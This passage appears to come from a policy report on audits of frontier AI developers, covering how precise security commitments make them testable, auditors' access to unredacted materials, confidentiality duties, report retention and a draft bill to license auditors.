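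How much an auditor can test also depends on how specific the developer's framework is. If the developer commits to having two people approve all access to plaintext weights, an auditor can check whether that happens on inference hosts. A commitment only to restrict access appropriately leaves little to check, so a developer with a vague framework may face an easier audit than one whose framework is precise.

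Auditors will be able to see more than the public. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give them all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. An auditor could then learn which six of Anthropic's controls have caveats and calculate the access count for a sample of hosts. DLA Piper (2026) adds that auditors must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Developers must also keep the unredacted audit reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. A draft federal bill would go further and have the government license and oversee the auditors.
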